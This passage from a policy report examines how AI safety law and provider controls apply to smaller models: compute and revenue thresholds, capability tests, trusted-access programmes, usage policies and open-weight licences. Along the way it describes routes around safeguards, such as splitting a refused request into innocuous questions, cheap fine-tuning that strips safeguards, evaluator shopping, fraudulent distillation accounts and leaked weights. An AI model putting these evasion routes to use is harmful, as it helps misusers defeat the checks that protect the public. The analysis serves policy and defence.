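Revenue and research spending describe the developer rather than the model. They are fairly easy to check, because large companies already keep audited accounts, and they exempt small firms by design. Anthropic's *The need for transparency in frontier AI* suggests annual revenue of about $100 million, or research or capital spending of about $1 billion, as possible thresholds. The *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, a proposed ballot initiative, lists several more measures of size, including a valuation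 above $10 billion and more than 500 employees working on AI. It has a separate requirement about the capability of the company's systems.

These figures are also easy to bargain over. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee recorded that amendments raised SB 53's revenue threshold for large developers to address opposition to the bill. The same amendments removed mandatory independent audits.

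Triggers based on a developer's finances don't work when the dangerous model comes from a small group. The person behind the undressing model has little revenue, and the university laboratory may have none.

### Laws that attach to a use

Some laws apply regardless of the model involved. Fraud is a crime whether or not the fraudster used a frontier model, and the EU's ban on undressing apps applies however much compute went into training. To enforce these laws, the authorities have to show what a product does or what a person did, rather than predict what a model might enable.

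This approach suits tools with a single harmful purpose. An undressing app has hardly any legitimate use, so a government can ban it as soon as someone offers it. A language model that writes scam letters also writes ordinary ones, so the law can usually act only against the scammer, often after the victim has lost the money, and punishment after a biological attack would come far too late.

### Which triggers catch which models

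The table applies each trigger separately to the three models.

| Trigger | Undressing model | Biological model | Efficient general model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: 10^26 FLOP | No | No | No |
| EU presumption: 10^25 FLOP | No | No | Yes |
| Designation under Annex XIII | Unlikely: too narrow | No: not general-purpose | Possible, but the presumption already applies |
| Capability tests for weapons and cyberattacks | No | Only if they cover biological design | Probably |
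| Capability test for sexual imagery | Yes | No | Only if it makes images |
| Trained mainly on biological sequences | No | Yes | No |
| 10,000 business users in the EU | No | No | Probably |
| Developer revenue above $500 million | No | No | No |
| Research spending above $100 million | No | No | Yes |
| Law against a use | Yes | Only against a person who seeks a weapon | Only against a person who commits a crime |

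The triggers based on the size of the training run or the company miss both smaller models. Capability tests could in principle catch all three, but only if the law required a different test for each kind of harm and somebody ran the tests on every image generator in circulation. For the undressing model, banning the use is much simpler. The biological model is harder to deal with, because its users may all have good reasons for using it until one of them decides to misuse it.

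### The dispute over 10^25

Most political debate in 2026 was about models like the efficient general model. In June, Anthropic (2026) published a framework for federal legislation that would cover only developers whose models take more than 10^25 FLOP to train and who either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic acknowledges that the compute needed for dangerous models may fall, and that a threshold based on capabilities may then make sense.

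In October the news site Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. David Sacks, who had advised the Trump administration on AI, objected the next day. In a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he accepted that some of the ideas could be reasonable for "true frontier companies" but predicted that the draft would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He returned to the subject on 30 November, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for federal legislation. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks argued that large laboratories could absorb compliance costs more easily than small rivals. The article puts leading models at about 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the proposed threshold of 10^25.

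A rough calculation supports part of this. If a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour, training a model with 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million chip-hours and costs about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford. At the same prices, the efficient general model would cost about $125 million to train.

But a start-up that spends $14 million on training would still fall outside Anthropic's framework unless it also met the revenue or spending condition. An Anthropic spokesperson, quoted in TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), said the draft bill represented the framework's proposals. If the bill kept both conditions, "most of Silicon Valley" seems a large exaggeration, at least for now. The comparison with 10^27 FLOP is also less informative than it seems, because most of the Claude models released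 in 2026 reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP.

Safety advocates attacked the same draft as too weak. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that they compared it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill already before Congress. They objected that the draft made dangerous models harder to block and set no standards for the evaluators who would test those models. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part that would override some state laws.

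California then went further than SB 53 in two stages, starting with the November 2026 report with baseline standards for all AI companies. The Governor's summary of the report includes no compute figure and no exemption for small firms. Taken literally, the summary would require independent testing even of a two-person start-up.

The bills that followed on 7 December are narrower. AB 1, the ASSURE Act, would lower California's threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 FLOP, according to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the sponsor's summary, says that some requirements would apply to every frontier developer. The strongest, including evaluators placed inside the company, would apply only to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier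 research and development. SB 27, a companion bill meant to slow AI development, also uses 10^25 FLOP but covers only developers that spend more than $1 billion.

| Law or proposal | Compute | Money | Covers the company behind the efficient general model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, full duties | 10^26 FLOP | Revenue above $500 million | No |
| Anthropic's framework | 10^25 FLOP | AI revenue above $500 million or research above $1 billion | No |
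| AB 1, strongest duties | 10^25 FLOP | Frontier research above $100 million | Yes, if at least a quarter of its research counts as frontier |
| SB 27 | 10^25 FLOP | Frontier research above $1 billion | No |

Sacks's objection is therefore stronger against AB 1 than against Anthropic's framework. Under AB 1, the start-up with the $14 million training run would have at least some duties, because the spending condition applies only to the strongest ones. The legislature can still change this, and its session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

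Other critics think 10^25 FLOP is too high for some purposes. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, who have advised one of SB 27's co-sponsors, support the bill in *Analyzing SB 27* (2026) but want to remove or revise its exemption for models below 10^25 FLOP. They expect companies to avoid the bill's limits by doing AI research with smaller models. They also note that the $1 billion condition counts only research on models above the threshold, so a company could reduce its total by moving work to models below it. They are concerned about automated AI research rather than misuse, but the same manoeuvre would weaken any duty that depends on these definitions.

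### What goes wrong with capability triggers

Capability tests seem to avoid this argument because they measure what legislators care about, but they have practical problems, starting with cost. A developer can check its training compute for almost nothing. Under a pure capability trigger, it would have to pay for tests just to find out whether the law applied. Much of that cost is the same for small and large firms. If a thorough set of tests cost $1 million, it would add about 7% to the cost of a $14 million training run, but less than 1% to the cost of a $125 million one.

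Proportionality was a central theme of the comments on NIST's guidance. Schuett and colleagues estimated that developers had released at least 180 models that met the executive order's clearer criteria on size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few, if any, of these models posed serious risks at the time. The order's remaining criterion, high performance at tasks that threaten security or public health, was vague enough that cautious companies might apply the guidance unnecessarily.

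Even so, they advised NIST to leave some ambiguity, because nobody knew exactly which models were dangerous. They suggested naming models that clearly qualify, such as those above 10^26 operations or above a set level of misuse-relevant capability, and others that clearly don't. Developers of the most capable models would follow the full set of practices, while developers of weaker models could follow lighter versions. NIST published a second draft in January 2025, with more guidance on open models, on biological, chemical and cyber misuse, and on judging a model's marginal risk.

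Another way to save money is to run a cheap test first and the expensive ones only if the result is worrying. Anthropic's framework has a rule of this type, which requires companies it already covers to publish a system card, a document describing a model's abilities and risks, when a new model is materially more capable in one of the listed risk areas or has materially weaker safeguards than an earlier one. A similar rule could let a small developer skip the full tests if its model did no better on standard benchmarks than models that others had already examined. It would work less well for models specialized in a narrow field, which can have a dangerous skill that doesn't show up in their general scores.

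Capability tests can also understate what a model can do. An evaluator who gives a model one attempt and no tools may get a much lower result than a criminal who gives it a hundred attempts and a programming environment. A model that refuses a dangerous question may still be able to answer it, so a low score can reflect refusal rather than inability. Careful evaluators remove the refusals, add tools and allow plenty of time, but each step raises the cost of testing.

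The test may also measure the wrong thing. CDT and Data & Society give the example of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. It may reasonably measure the power to manipulate people if the model will discuss politics, but it is of little use for a model that only sets reminders. A legal trigger requires agreement on such choices, which the political proposals mostly leave for later. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of an OpenAI plan, found that the plan gave far more detail on how federal law would override state law than on how to measure the models.

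A test result also describes only the model as it was when tested. CDT and Data & Society warn that companies building on a model often adapt it in ways that bypass its safeguards, sometimes by accident. Legislators have tried to deal with this by treating a heavily modified model as a new one. The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, which Newsom vetoed, had a clause for fine-tuned versions of covered models, but the clause applied only if the computing power for fine-tuning cost more than $10 million.

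That is far more than harmful fine-tuning needs. Fine-tuning on ten million tokens, the example in the previous section, would take 20 minutes on the chip assumed above and cost about 70 cents. No regulator could require a new evaluation after every change that small. For an open-weight model, the evaluator can instead fine-tune a copy on dangerous material, test it, and treat the result as the model's real ability. This gives a better estimate of what a determined user could achieve, though a user with better data might still go further.

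Finally, developers have reasons to avoid a bad result, and they can do so by choosing easy tests, leaving out a dangerous subject or hiring a lenient evaluator. Anthropic's framework calls the last of these "evaluator shopping" and suggests that government agencies could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. The leaked draft bill was weaker on this point because it let evaluators certify themselves. Stanciuc's outlet reported that Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI said auditors would compete to offer the least demanding checks at the lowest price.

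California is trying to close this gap. A recently signed law, AB 1405, creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. AB 1 would have the state assign the evaluators who work inside large developers. These measures help only with developers the state knows about. Someone who fine-tunes an image generator at home and uploads it under a false name won't hire an evaluator, so its users will be the first to learn what it can do.

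## Controlling who may use a model

When tests show that a hosted model can help with something dangerous, its provider can still release it to the public but restrict the risky abilities for everyone except people it has checked. This arrangement is known as trusted access. By late 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic ran such programmes for cybersecurity and biology. The method works the same way whether a hosted model was trained with 10^23 or 10^26 FLOP.

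### From account to withdrawal

Penetration-testing firms break into their clients' computer systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. If a small firm wants a Claude model to write exploits but the model's filters keep blocking the work, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out what the firm has to do.

The firm opens an Enterprise account, or an API account that lets its own software send requests to the model, and an administrator applies on behalf of everyone. The administrator shows a government photo ID, may have to take a live selfie, and supplies the firm's legal name, address and registration number. The firm must then show that it does this work. An industry accreditation can be enough. A small firm without one can show a year of business registration, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates and a redacted sample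 of recent work. The firm must also attest to security controls, such as background checks on staff.

Anthropic then assigns a tier. The tier for offensive work covers up to 75 people, who get no new access until the administrator switches it on. The cybersecurity filters are then supposed to allow exploit development, though they still wrongly block some work. The biology filters don't change, and every tier still forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and the mass destruction of data. By default, approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The firm's whole business is testing its clients' systems, and for that it needs a second approval for each service it sells.

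Anthropic normally requires members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse, and people review what its automated systems flag. It can limit or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Most people who use AI models never go through any of this. The table compares five kinds of access.

| Kind of access | What the provider knows | What it can do about misuse |
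|---|---|---|
| Anonymous use | Little more than a network address | Block the address, though the user can return from another |
| Ordinary account | An email address and perhaps a payment card | Close the account, though the user can open another |
| Verified account | A checked identity | Ban the person as well as the account |
| Trusted access | Identity, line of work and stated purpose | Withdraw the extra abilities and enforce a contract |
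| Release to selected partners | A short list of organisations it chose itself | Watch each one closely and end the arrangement |

An identity check makes it harder for a banned user to return, but it provides very little evidence of why someone wants the model. Trusted access adds evidence of purpose. Release to partners goes further because the provider decides whom to approach. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of organisations access to the company's most capable model, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026).

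A provider can also change the kind of access it offers as it learns more. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra to customers of its cybersecurity programme before releasing it more widely, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra*. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, describes such staged releases as a way to observe how one group uses a model before admitting the next.

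### One virology question, two users

Whether a request is safe to answer can depend on who is asking, which a filter that reads only the text cannot check. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) gives the example of a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this to choose a target. Someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system could ask the same question, as one of many harmless-looking questions that together replace a request the model would refuse. Either person could say that they work on vaccines.

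In biology, medical research often overlaps with work that could cause harm. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that makers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from research on toxic components of snake venom.

Wybitul proposes matching the user's credentials to the risk category of the answer. The provider defines the categories in advance and publishes the credentials each requires. A classifier sorts each answer into a category, and the system checks whether the user holds the required credentials.

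The suggested first version has only two categories: everyday content, which requires no credentials, and advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity, which require proof of an institutional affiliation. Users would need a working email address at the organisation and confirmation from someone authorised to speak for it, and an outside company would check both. Clearly harmful requests would be refused whoever sent them.

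If an unverified user asks the antibody question, the model begins to answer, but the classifier detects advanced virology and the system finds no matching credential. The system then stops the answer and tells the user which verification would unlock it. A verified researcher who asks the same question gets the full answer, and the system keeps a record for later audits.

When the classifier isn't sure, Wybitul would let the model finish its answer but would log the exchange for later review. This spares ordinary users many wrongful refusals, but an attacker who keeps every question near the borderline could collect the answers before anyone reviews the log.

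Wybitul's proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no test of it. It relies on affiliation as a stand-in for intent, but someone with a real laboratory job can still intend harm. Its most persuasive claim is that credentials could make models more useful to legitimate researchers, since a provider that knows its users need not refuse every ambiguous request. OpenAI has since built a biology model on similar reasoning. According to OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5*, the company trained the model not to refuse sophisticated questions and made trusted access the primary safeguard.

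### The programmes for cybersecurity

The tiers in OpenAI's cybersecurity programme, Daybreak, resemble Anthropic's, although Anthropic has a third tier for tests on systems whose failure could endanger many people.

| Tier | Who may apply | Work it opens |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work such as malware analysis and incident response |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Penetration testing and exploit development, including with specialised models |
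| Anthropic, Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Defensive work, including checks on whether a flaw is real |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Penetration testing and exploit development |
| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |

An individual who wants Daybreak Blue must be at least 18 and have a paid plan. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* adds that the applicant goes through a government ID check and a know-your-customer check, the kind banks make. Daybreak Red doesn't accept individual applications, and its newest specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires another approval.

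Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government. According to an October 2026 edition of its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic may turn an organisation away from the programme if it cannot confirm what the organisation does, or if it fears that a government could force the organisation to hand over its access. The company is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

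Published figures on enrolment are sparse. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI expands Trusted Access for GPT-5.4-Cyber* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI was expanding the programme from a limited pilot to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. In their programme guides, the two companies don't disclose how many applicants they refuse, how often they withdraw access or how much misuse they find among approved users. Without those numbers, outsiders can judge how strict the rules are but not how well they work.

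### The programmes for biology

Access to biology models is narrower. Organisations that want to use OpenAI's general models for life sciences work apply through *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*. Applicants must have a verifiable identity, affiliation and authority to apply, and a research purpose that fits their institution's mission.

Users get access to the specialised models through a separate route. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a Discovery tier for everyday tasks, such as interpreting protocols and planning experiments, and a Research tier for frontier work. Discovery has stricter monitoring and uses an older model. Companies and institutions with an OpenAI business contract can apply, and OpenAI offers an academic plan for laboratories at US universities.

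Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with filters that blocked almost all biology questions. When a filter blocks a question, a weaker model, Opus 5, answers it instead. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that a new filter had reduced how often this happened by about 85% in its tests, mostly benefiting people with health or school questions. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so Fable wasn't yet usable for professional biology or drug development.

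Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers professionals a way around that restriction. The trade publication R&D World reported that Anthropic had begun giving selected US organisations access to Claude Mythos through the invitation-only programme, which was developed with the US government. Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 have identical weights, so the public and approved laboratories get the same underlying model with different safeguards.

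### Smaller and older models

These checks apply to some older models. OpenAI includes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Daybreak, alongside several newer models. Anyone with suitable account access can use them with standard safeguards, and verification only reduces refusals. Approval for Blue is enough to reduce refusals on these older models and some of the GPT-6 family, but the later GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol require approval for Red.

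Anthropic's earlier, single-tier programme covered Opus 4.7 and 4.8, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. The new tiers start with later models in the Mythos, Opus and Sonnet lines. Anthropic lists no models from Haiku, its line of small models, and does not explain why. Perhaps it considers them too weak at offensive work for verification to matter.

Most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, so Anthropic's programme probably already covers some models that California's SB 53 does not. But these are strong models from a company that can afford a verification office. A start-up that hosts a fine-tuned image generator has to decide for itself whether to check its users, and every check gives customers a reason to switch to a competitor.

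NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that access to a specialised biological tool depend on the tool's risk, regardless of who made it.

### Stolen accounts, false credentials and leaked weights

The easiest way around an identity check may be to use an account that has already passed it. Both companies have tightened sign-in to prevent this. Individual members of Daybreak must now own a physical security key whose secret cannot be copied to another device. Anthropic makes members replace their API keys, the passwords that software uses, at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 even its lowest tier will no longer allow long-lived keys. These rules make a stolen password, or an old key found in published code, much less useful to a thief.

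Such measures do little if the account holder is willing to share access. An approved user could pass a stranger's questions to the model and sell the answers, and the sign-in would look normal. OpenAI forbids resale and access for outside customers, while Anthropic limits the number of users in its upper tiers. For biology, OpenAI requires organisations to have someone in charge of insider threats and to report suspected misuse within 24 hours. These rules give a provider grounds to act once it notices a problem. There seem to be no public counts of stolen or resold trusted accounts.

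Applicants can also lie about their work. Anthropic prefers evidence that it can confirm independently, such as an entry in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. Checking evidence this way should stop a crude forgery, but it won't stop a qualified person who hides their purpose.

Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* reports that the researchers had evaded geographic restrictions and tried to hide the purpose of their work. Anthropic doesn't know whether they wanted to make a weapon. Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons* reports that the company banned accounts and described five cases of worrying biological research in a 154-page report on misuse. The cases show why a scientific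 career is weak proof of good intentions and why providers keep monitoring people after approval. They don't show that trusted access failed, since neither article reports that the researchers had been approved for it.

Access control no longer works once a model's weights leak. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 use the same weights, and someone who stole them could run the model without the company's identity checks, filters or logs.

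### Privacy, delay and exclusion

These checks require honest users to hand over an identity document and sometimes a photograph of their face, and to accept that the provider may keep and read their work. A security team's requests may describe flaws it hasn't fixed yet, which makes the stored data valuable to a thief. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data on infrastructure they control, and already exempts some from retention. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that access controls without detailed monitoring may suit users who handle classified information. Every such exemption leaves the provider with less data to examine for misuse.

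Applicants also have to wait for a decision. Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though in early December 2026 high demand was slowing Red Team decisions. It has no target time for Specialized Access. Applicants who qualify for a lower tier can use it while they wait, which helps a team that mostly does defensive work but not one that needs to test an exploit during an attack.

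Verification can also go wrong, and users have little chance of appeal. After a technical error in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from some individual Daybreak users and invited them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Its support staff cannot override a verification decision or explain the checks behind it. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a security researcher describes passing the identity check but still being turned down, although Anthropic had approved them immediately. Support reportedly had no way to escalate the case. This is one person's account, but it is consistent with OpenAI's stated rules.

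Access controls probably burden people outside large institutions the most. Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest cybersecurity tier at either company, and only with a paid plan. Daybreak isn't available in every region. American laboratories on OpenAI's academic plan for GPT-Rosalind can get free seats. A university vaccine laboratory in Kenya couldn't use that plan, so its institution would need a business contract before the laboratory could apply.

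Anthropic's alternative evidence for small testing firms is sensible, and so is Wybitul's suggestion that providers publish their requirements so that people can obtain credentials in advance. But neither fully solves the problem for independent researchers. Providers trust an institution partly because it can supervise its staff, sign a contract and pay damages, and someone who works alone can offer very little of that.

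### When a gate lowers marginal risk

Even a perfectly run access programme does little if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue that access controls "fall apart once models become widely available". They cite open-weight releases, leaks, and developers who independently reproduce a restricted model's abilities. Their position paper doesn't measure how much attackers gain from these alternatives. They would also still restrict some access, by confining offensive AI agents to audited test networks.

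In June 2026, the US government and Anthropic disagreed over whether other models could substitute for a restricted one. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Amazon researchers had used Claude Fable 5 to get information on how to conduct a cyberattack. The government responded on 12 June by ordering that access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 be suspended for all foreign nationals. Anthropic argued that any sufficiently capable model, including its older Opus 4.8, could have found the same flaw and produced an exploit. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5*, the government lifted the controls on 30 June.

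Anthropic had an obvious interest in that argument, but it may still have been right about the exploit. On biology, it takes the opposite position about the same model, writing in its August post that Fable 5 could give a malicious user capabilities "they could not find anywhere else". The two positions are compatible, because a model can have many substitutes for one task and none for another.

A simple formula shows what matters. If A people want to cause a particular harm, the number of successful attacks that a gate prevents is roughly

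A × s × (p − q)

where s is the share of those people whom the gate keeps out, p is their chance of success with the gated model, and q is their chance with the best alternative they can actually use.

In an invented example, 1,000 people attempt an attack, and access controls keep 80% of them from using a model that would give each a 5% chance of success. If the best alternative gives them a 1% chance, the controls prevent about 32 successful attacks. If a good open-weight model raises that chance to 4%, the controls prevent 8, and at 5% they prevent none. Better identity checks can keep out more attackers, but they don't prevent any successful attacks if the alternative is just as effective.

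Gating a below-threshold model therefore lowers marginal risk when it keeps out at least some attackers who have no equally useful substitute. To be worthwhile, it must also prevent more harm than it causes by delaying defenders and researchers. The three invented models from the previous section differ on this condition.

- **The undressing model.** Identity checks on the app would achieve little while people can download similar generators, although they might deter a teenager who wouldn't know how to install one.
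- **The biological model.** The laboratory has already published the weights, so there is nothing left to gate. If it had hosted the model instead, and no equivalent existed, checking users could have been well worth the trouble.
- **The efficient general model.** If the company hosts it, trusted access can keep its strongest abilities from most criminals until an open-weight model matches them.

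Controlling access to the efficient general model may protect against misuse for only months, since the best open-weight models are now about that many months behind the best closed ones. The protection may last a little longer against unskilled attackers, who can't use an open-weight model as well as an expert can, at least until someone builds an easy-to-use app with it.

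## Usage policies and licences

A usage policy is the part of a provider's terms that lists forbidden uses. It applies to everyone who uses a hosted model, whereas trusted access applies only to users the provider has vetted. Legally, the policy is a contract term that customers accept in return for access. An open-weight model has no accounts to close, so a developer who wants to forbid certain uses has to do so in the licence that comes with the weights.

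### How a rule becomes a ban

A provider can enforce its usage policy without first proving a violation in court. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* allows the company to warn a user, or to limit, suspend or end their access, on suspicion of a violation alone. Breaking a usage policy isn't in itself a crime, and the provider cannot fine or arrest anyone for it.

OpenAI required developers to register the applications they built on its models until November 2022, when it switched to automated and manual monitoring, according to the changelog in its *Usage policies* (2026). Enforcement now usually starts only after a sign of possible misuse. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists the company's detection tools and enforcement staff, outside partners and public information as sources of such signs. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if they can, who the user was.

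OpenAI's policy forbids fraud and impersonation. In a 2026 case, WhatsApp passed OpenAI a lead about a scam operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes the network investigators found, which was very likely in Cambodia. Its members ran fake dating profiles, posed as police officers demanding fines and made images of forged passports. OpenAI banned the accounts, shared its findings with other companies and the authorities, and took steps to make it harder for the group to return.

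Both companies also report child sexual abuse material. Anthropic (2026) sent 5,005 pieces of content to the US clearing house for such reports in the second half of 2025, up from 613 in the first half. It had meanwhile added classifiers to its older method of matching uploads against known images, so much of the increase may reflect better detection.

### What the two providers forbid

Anthropic and OpenAI both updated their usage policies in November 2026. Anthropic's current version took effect on 12 November, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page on ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms. OpenAI's took effect on 20 November. The two policies largely agree on serious misuse. Both forbid weapons development, malicious hacking, fraud, child sexual abuse material and sexual images made without consent.

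Anthropic's and OpenAI's usage policies differ more on legal activities. Anthropic forbids all sexually explicit content, while OpenAI's list of prohibited uses has no general ban on it for adults. OpenAI forbids political campaigning and real-money gambling, while Anthropic's political rules mostly concern deception and voter suppression.

Some rules depend on permission. Anthropic lets a security tester attack a system only if its owner has agreed. OpenAI can grant a partner an exception for a particular use.

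Both policies also restrict distillation, which can move a dangerous ability into a model below a compute threshold. OpenAI says it does so because training on its models' outputs can transfer their capabilities without their safeguards. Its ban covers models meant to substitute for its own, and includes using its models to score, rank or filter another developer's training data.

### What the licences on open weights forbid

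Three popular families of open-weight models, Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen, have quite different terms.

Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* incorporates the *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, which forbids uses including crime, malware, weapons development, fraud and impersonation. The policy also forbids users from removing the model's safety measures, so someone who fine-tunes Llama 4 to remove its refusals breaks the licence even if they never use the result to cause harm.

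Google took a similar approach with its earlier Gemma models. Its *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) require anyone who passes on a copy to include the same restrictions in their own terms. The restrictions also cover models that developers distil from Gemma.

Google dropped these restrictions for its newest models. It released Gemma 4, whose largest version has 31 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence (Google, *Gemma 4*, 2026). This standard software licence lets people use, modify and sell the model for any purpose as long as they keep the legal notices and mark their changes. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) reports that the licences for Qwen, Mistral's models and Microsoft's Phi have no behavioural restrictions either.

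| Terms | Forbidden uses | Who can enforce them | Against whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy | Serious misuse, sexually explicit content, unauthorised distillation | Anthropic | Anyone who sends requests to Claude, including through another company's product |
| OpenAI's policy | Serious misuse, political campaigning, gambling, training rival models | OpenAI | Users of its services, including companies that build on its models |
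| Llama 4 licence | Serious misuse, removing safety measures | Meta | People and companies that accept the licence |
| Gemma terms before Gemma 4 | Illegal uses and those on Google's separate list | Google, and distributors through their own terms | Users, distributors and developers of derived models |
| Apache 2.0 (Gemma 4) | None | Nobody, as far as use is concerned | Nobody; ordinary criminal law still applies |

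Only a minority of licensed models have behavioural restrictions. McDuff and colleagues examined 1.7 million models on Hugging Face, of which almost 650,000 had a licence. About 12% of the licensed models had behavioural restrictions, and 61.5% had ordinary open-source licences. Earlier research that they cite put the restricted share above 20% after rapid growth from mid-2022, though the two counts may not be fully comparable.

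### Whether a licence can be enforced

The older Gemma terms reserve Google's right to restrict a violator's use "remotely or otherwise". Google could plausibly do this when a cloud company hosts the model, but it can't remotely disable an ordinary file of weights on a private computer. A Llama clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Llama Community License Agreement* lets Meta end the agreement after a breach and then requires the user to delete the model, but Meta has no way to check whether the user does.

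The legal basis is also uncertain. A software licence normally relies on copyright. Someone who breaks its conditions may be copying the software without permission, and the owner can sue for infringement. But *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that US copyright may not protect model weights, because copyright requires a human author and a training program sets the weights automatically. Even if a court found enough human authorship, it might treat the weights as a functional object that copyright doesn't cover.

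The article also cites *MDY v. Blizzard*, a 2010 US ruling that breaking a term of a software licence can infringe copyright if the term is connected to the owner's rights under copyright law. Players of World of Warcraft had used a program that played the game for them. The court treated the game's ban on such programs as an ordinary contractual promise, so breaking it did not infringe copyright. A ban on writing phishing emails looks much the same, because it has little to do with copying.

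Meta could still sue for breach of contract, but only if the user had accepted the licence. Damages would usually cover only Meta's own losses, which would be almost nothing if someone used Llama to defraud a pensioner. The pensioner, who would bear most of the loss, isn't a party to the licence.

A company can sometimes get material taken down without a court deciding whether copyright protects model weights. After the weights of the first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta sent GitHub a copyright notice, and GitHub removed a tool for downloading them. Copies of the weights stayed in circulation.

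### What the bans have achieved

The largest published numbers are counts of closed accounts. Anthropic (2025) gave figures for the second half of 2024, and its August 2025 and January 2026 updates covered the following year.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 |
| January to June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 |
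| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 |

Anthropic also bans people for breaking its other terms, such as the rules on which countries may use Claude, so these figures don't count misuse alone. The appeals provide little evidence of how often it bans the wrong person. In the latest period about 3% of appeals succeeded, but fewer than 4% of banned accounts led to an appeal, and innocent users may have switched to another service instead of appealing.

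The companies' threat reports give more detail about what people were doing. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing those with enough detail to analyse. About two-thirds had used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). The 832 accounts were less than 0.1% of the accounts Anthropic banned in that period.

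OpenAI said in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) that it had disrupted and reported more than 40 networks since February 2024, including scam centres, hackers and covert propaganda campaigns. It has continued to find such campaigns, and Antoniuk (2026) reported further bans in October 2026 in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

Distillation campaigns can involve far more accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused the Chinese laboratories DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, an average of almost 700 per account. In October OpenAI linked more than 15,000 accounts to a campaign to distil the model behind ChatGPT, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026).

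Less powerful models are misused too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, including espionage, fraud, surveillance and biological misuse. The people involved used Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Only one case, which involved distillation, used the stronger Fable or Mythos models. Some of the models used were probably below the compute threshold in California's SB 53, since most of the Claude models released in 2026 reportedly were.

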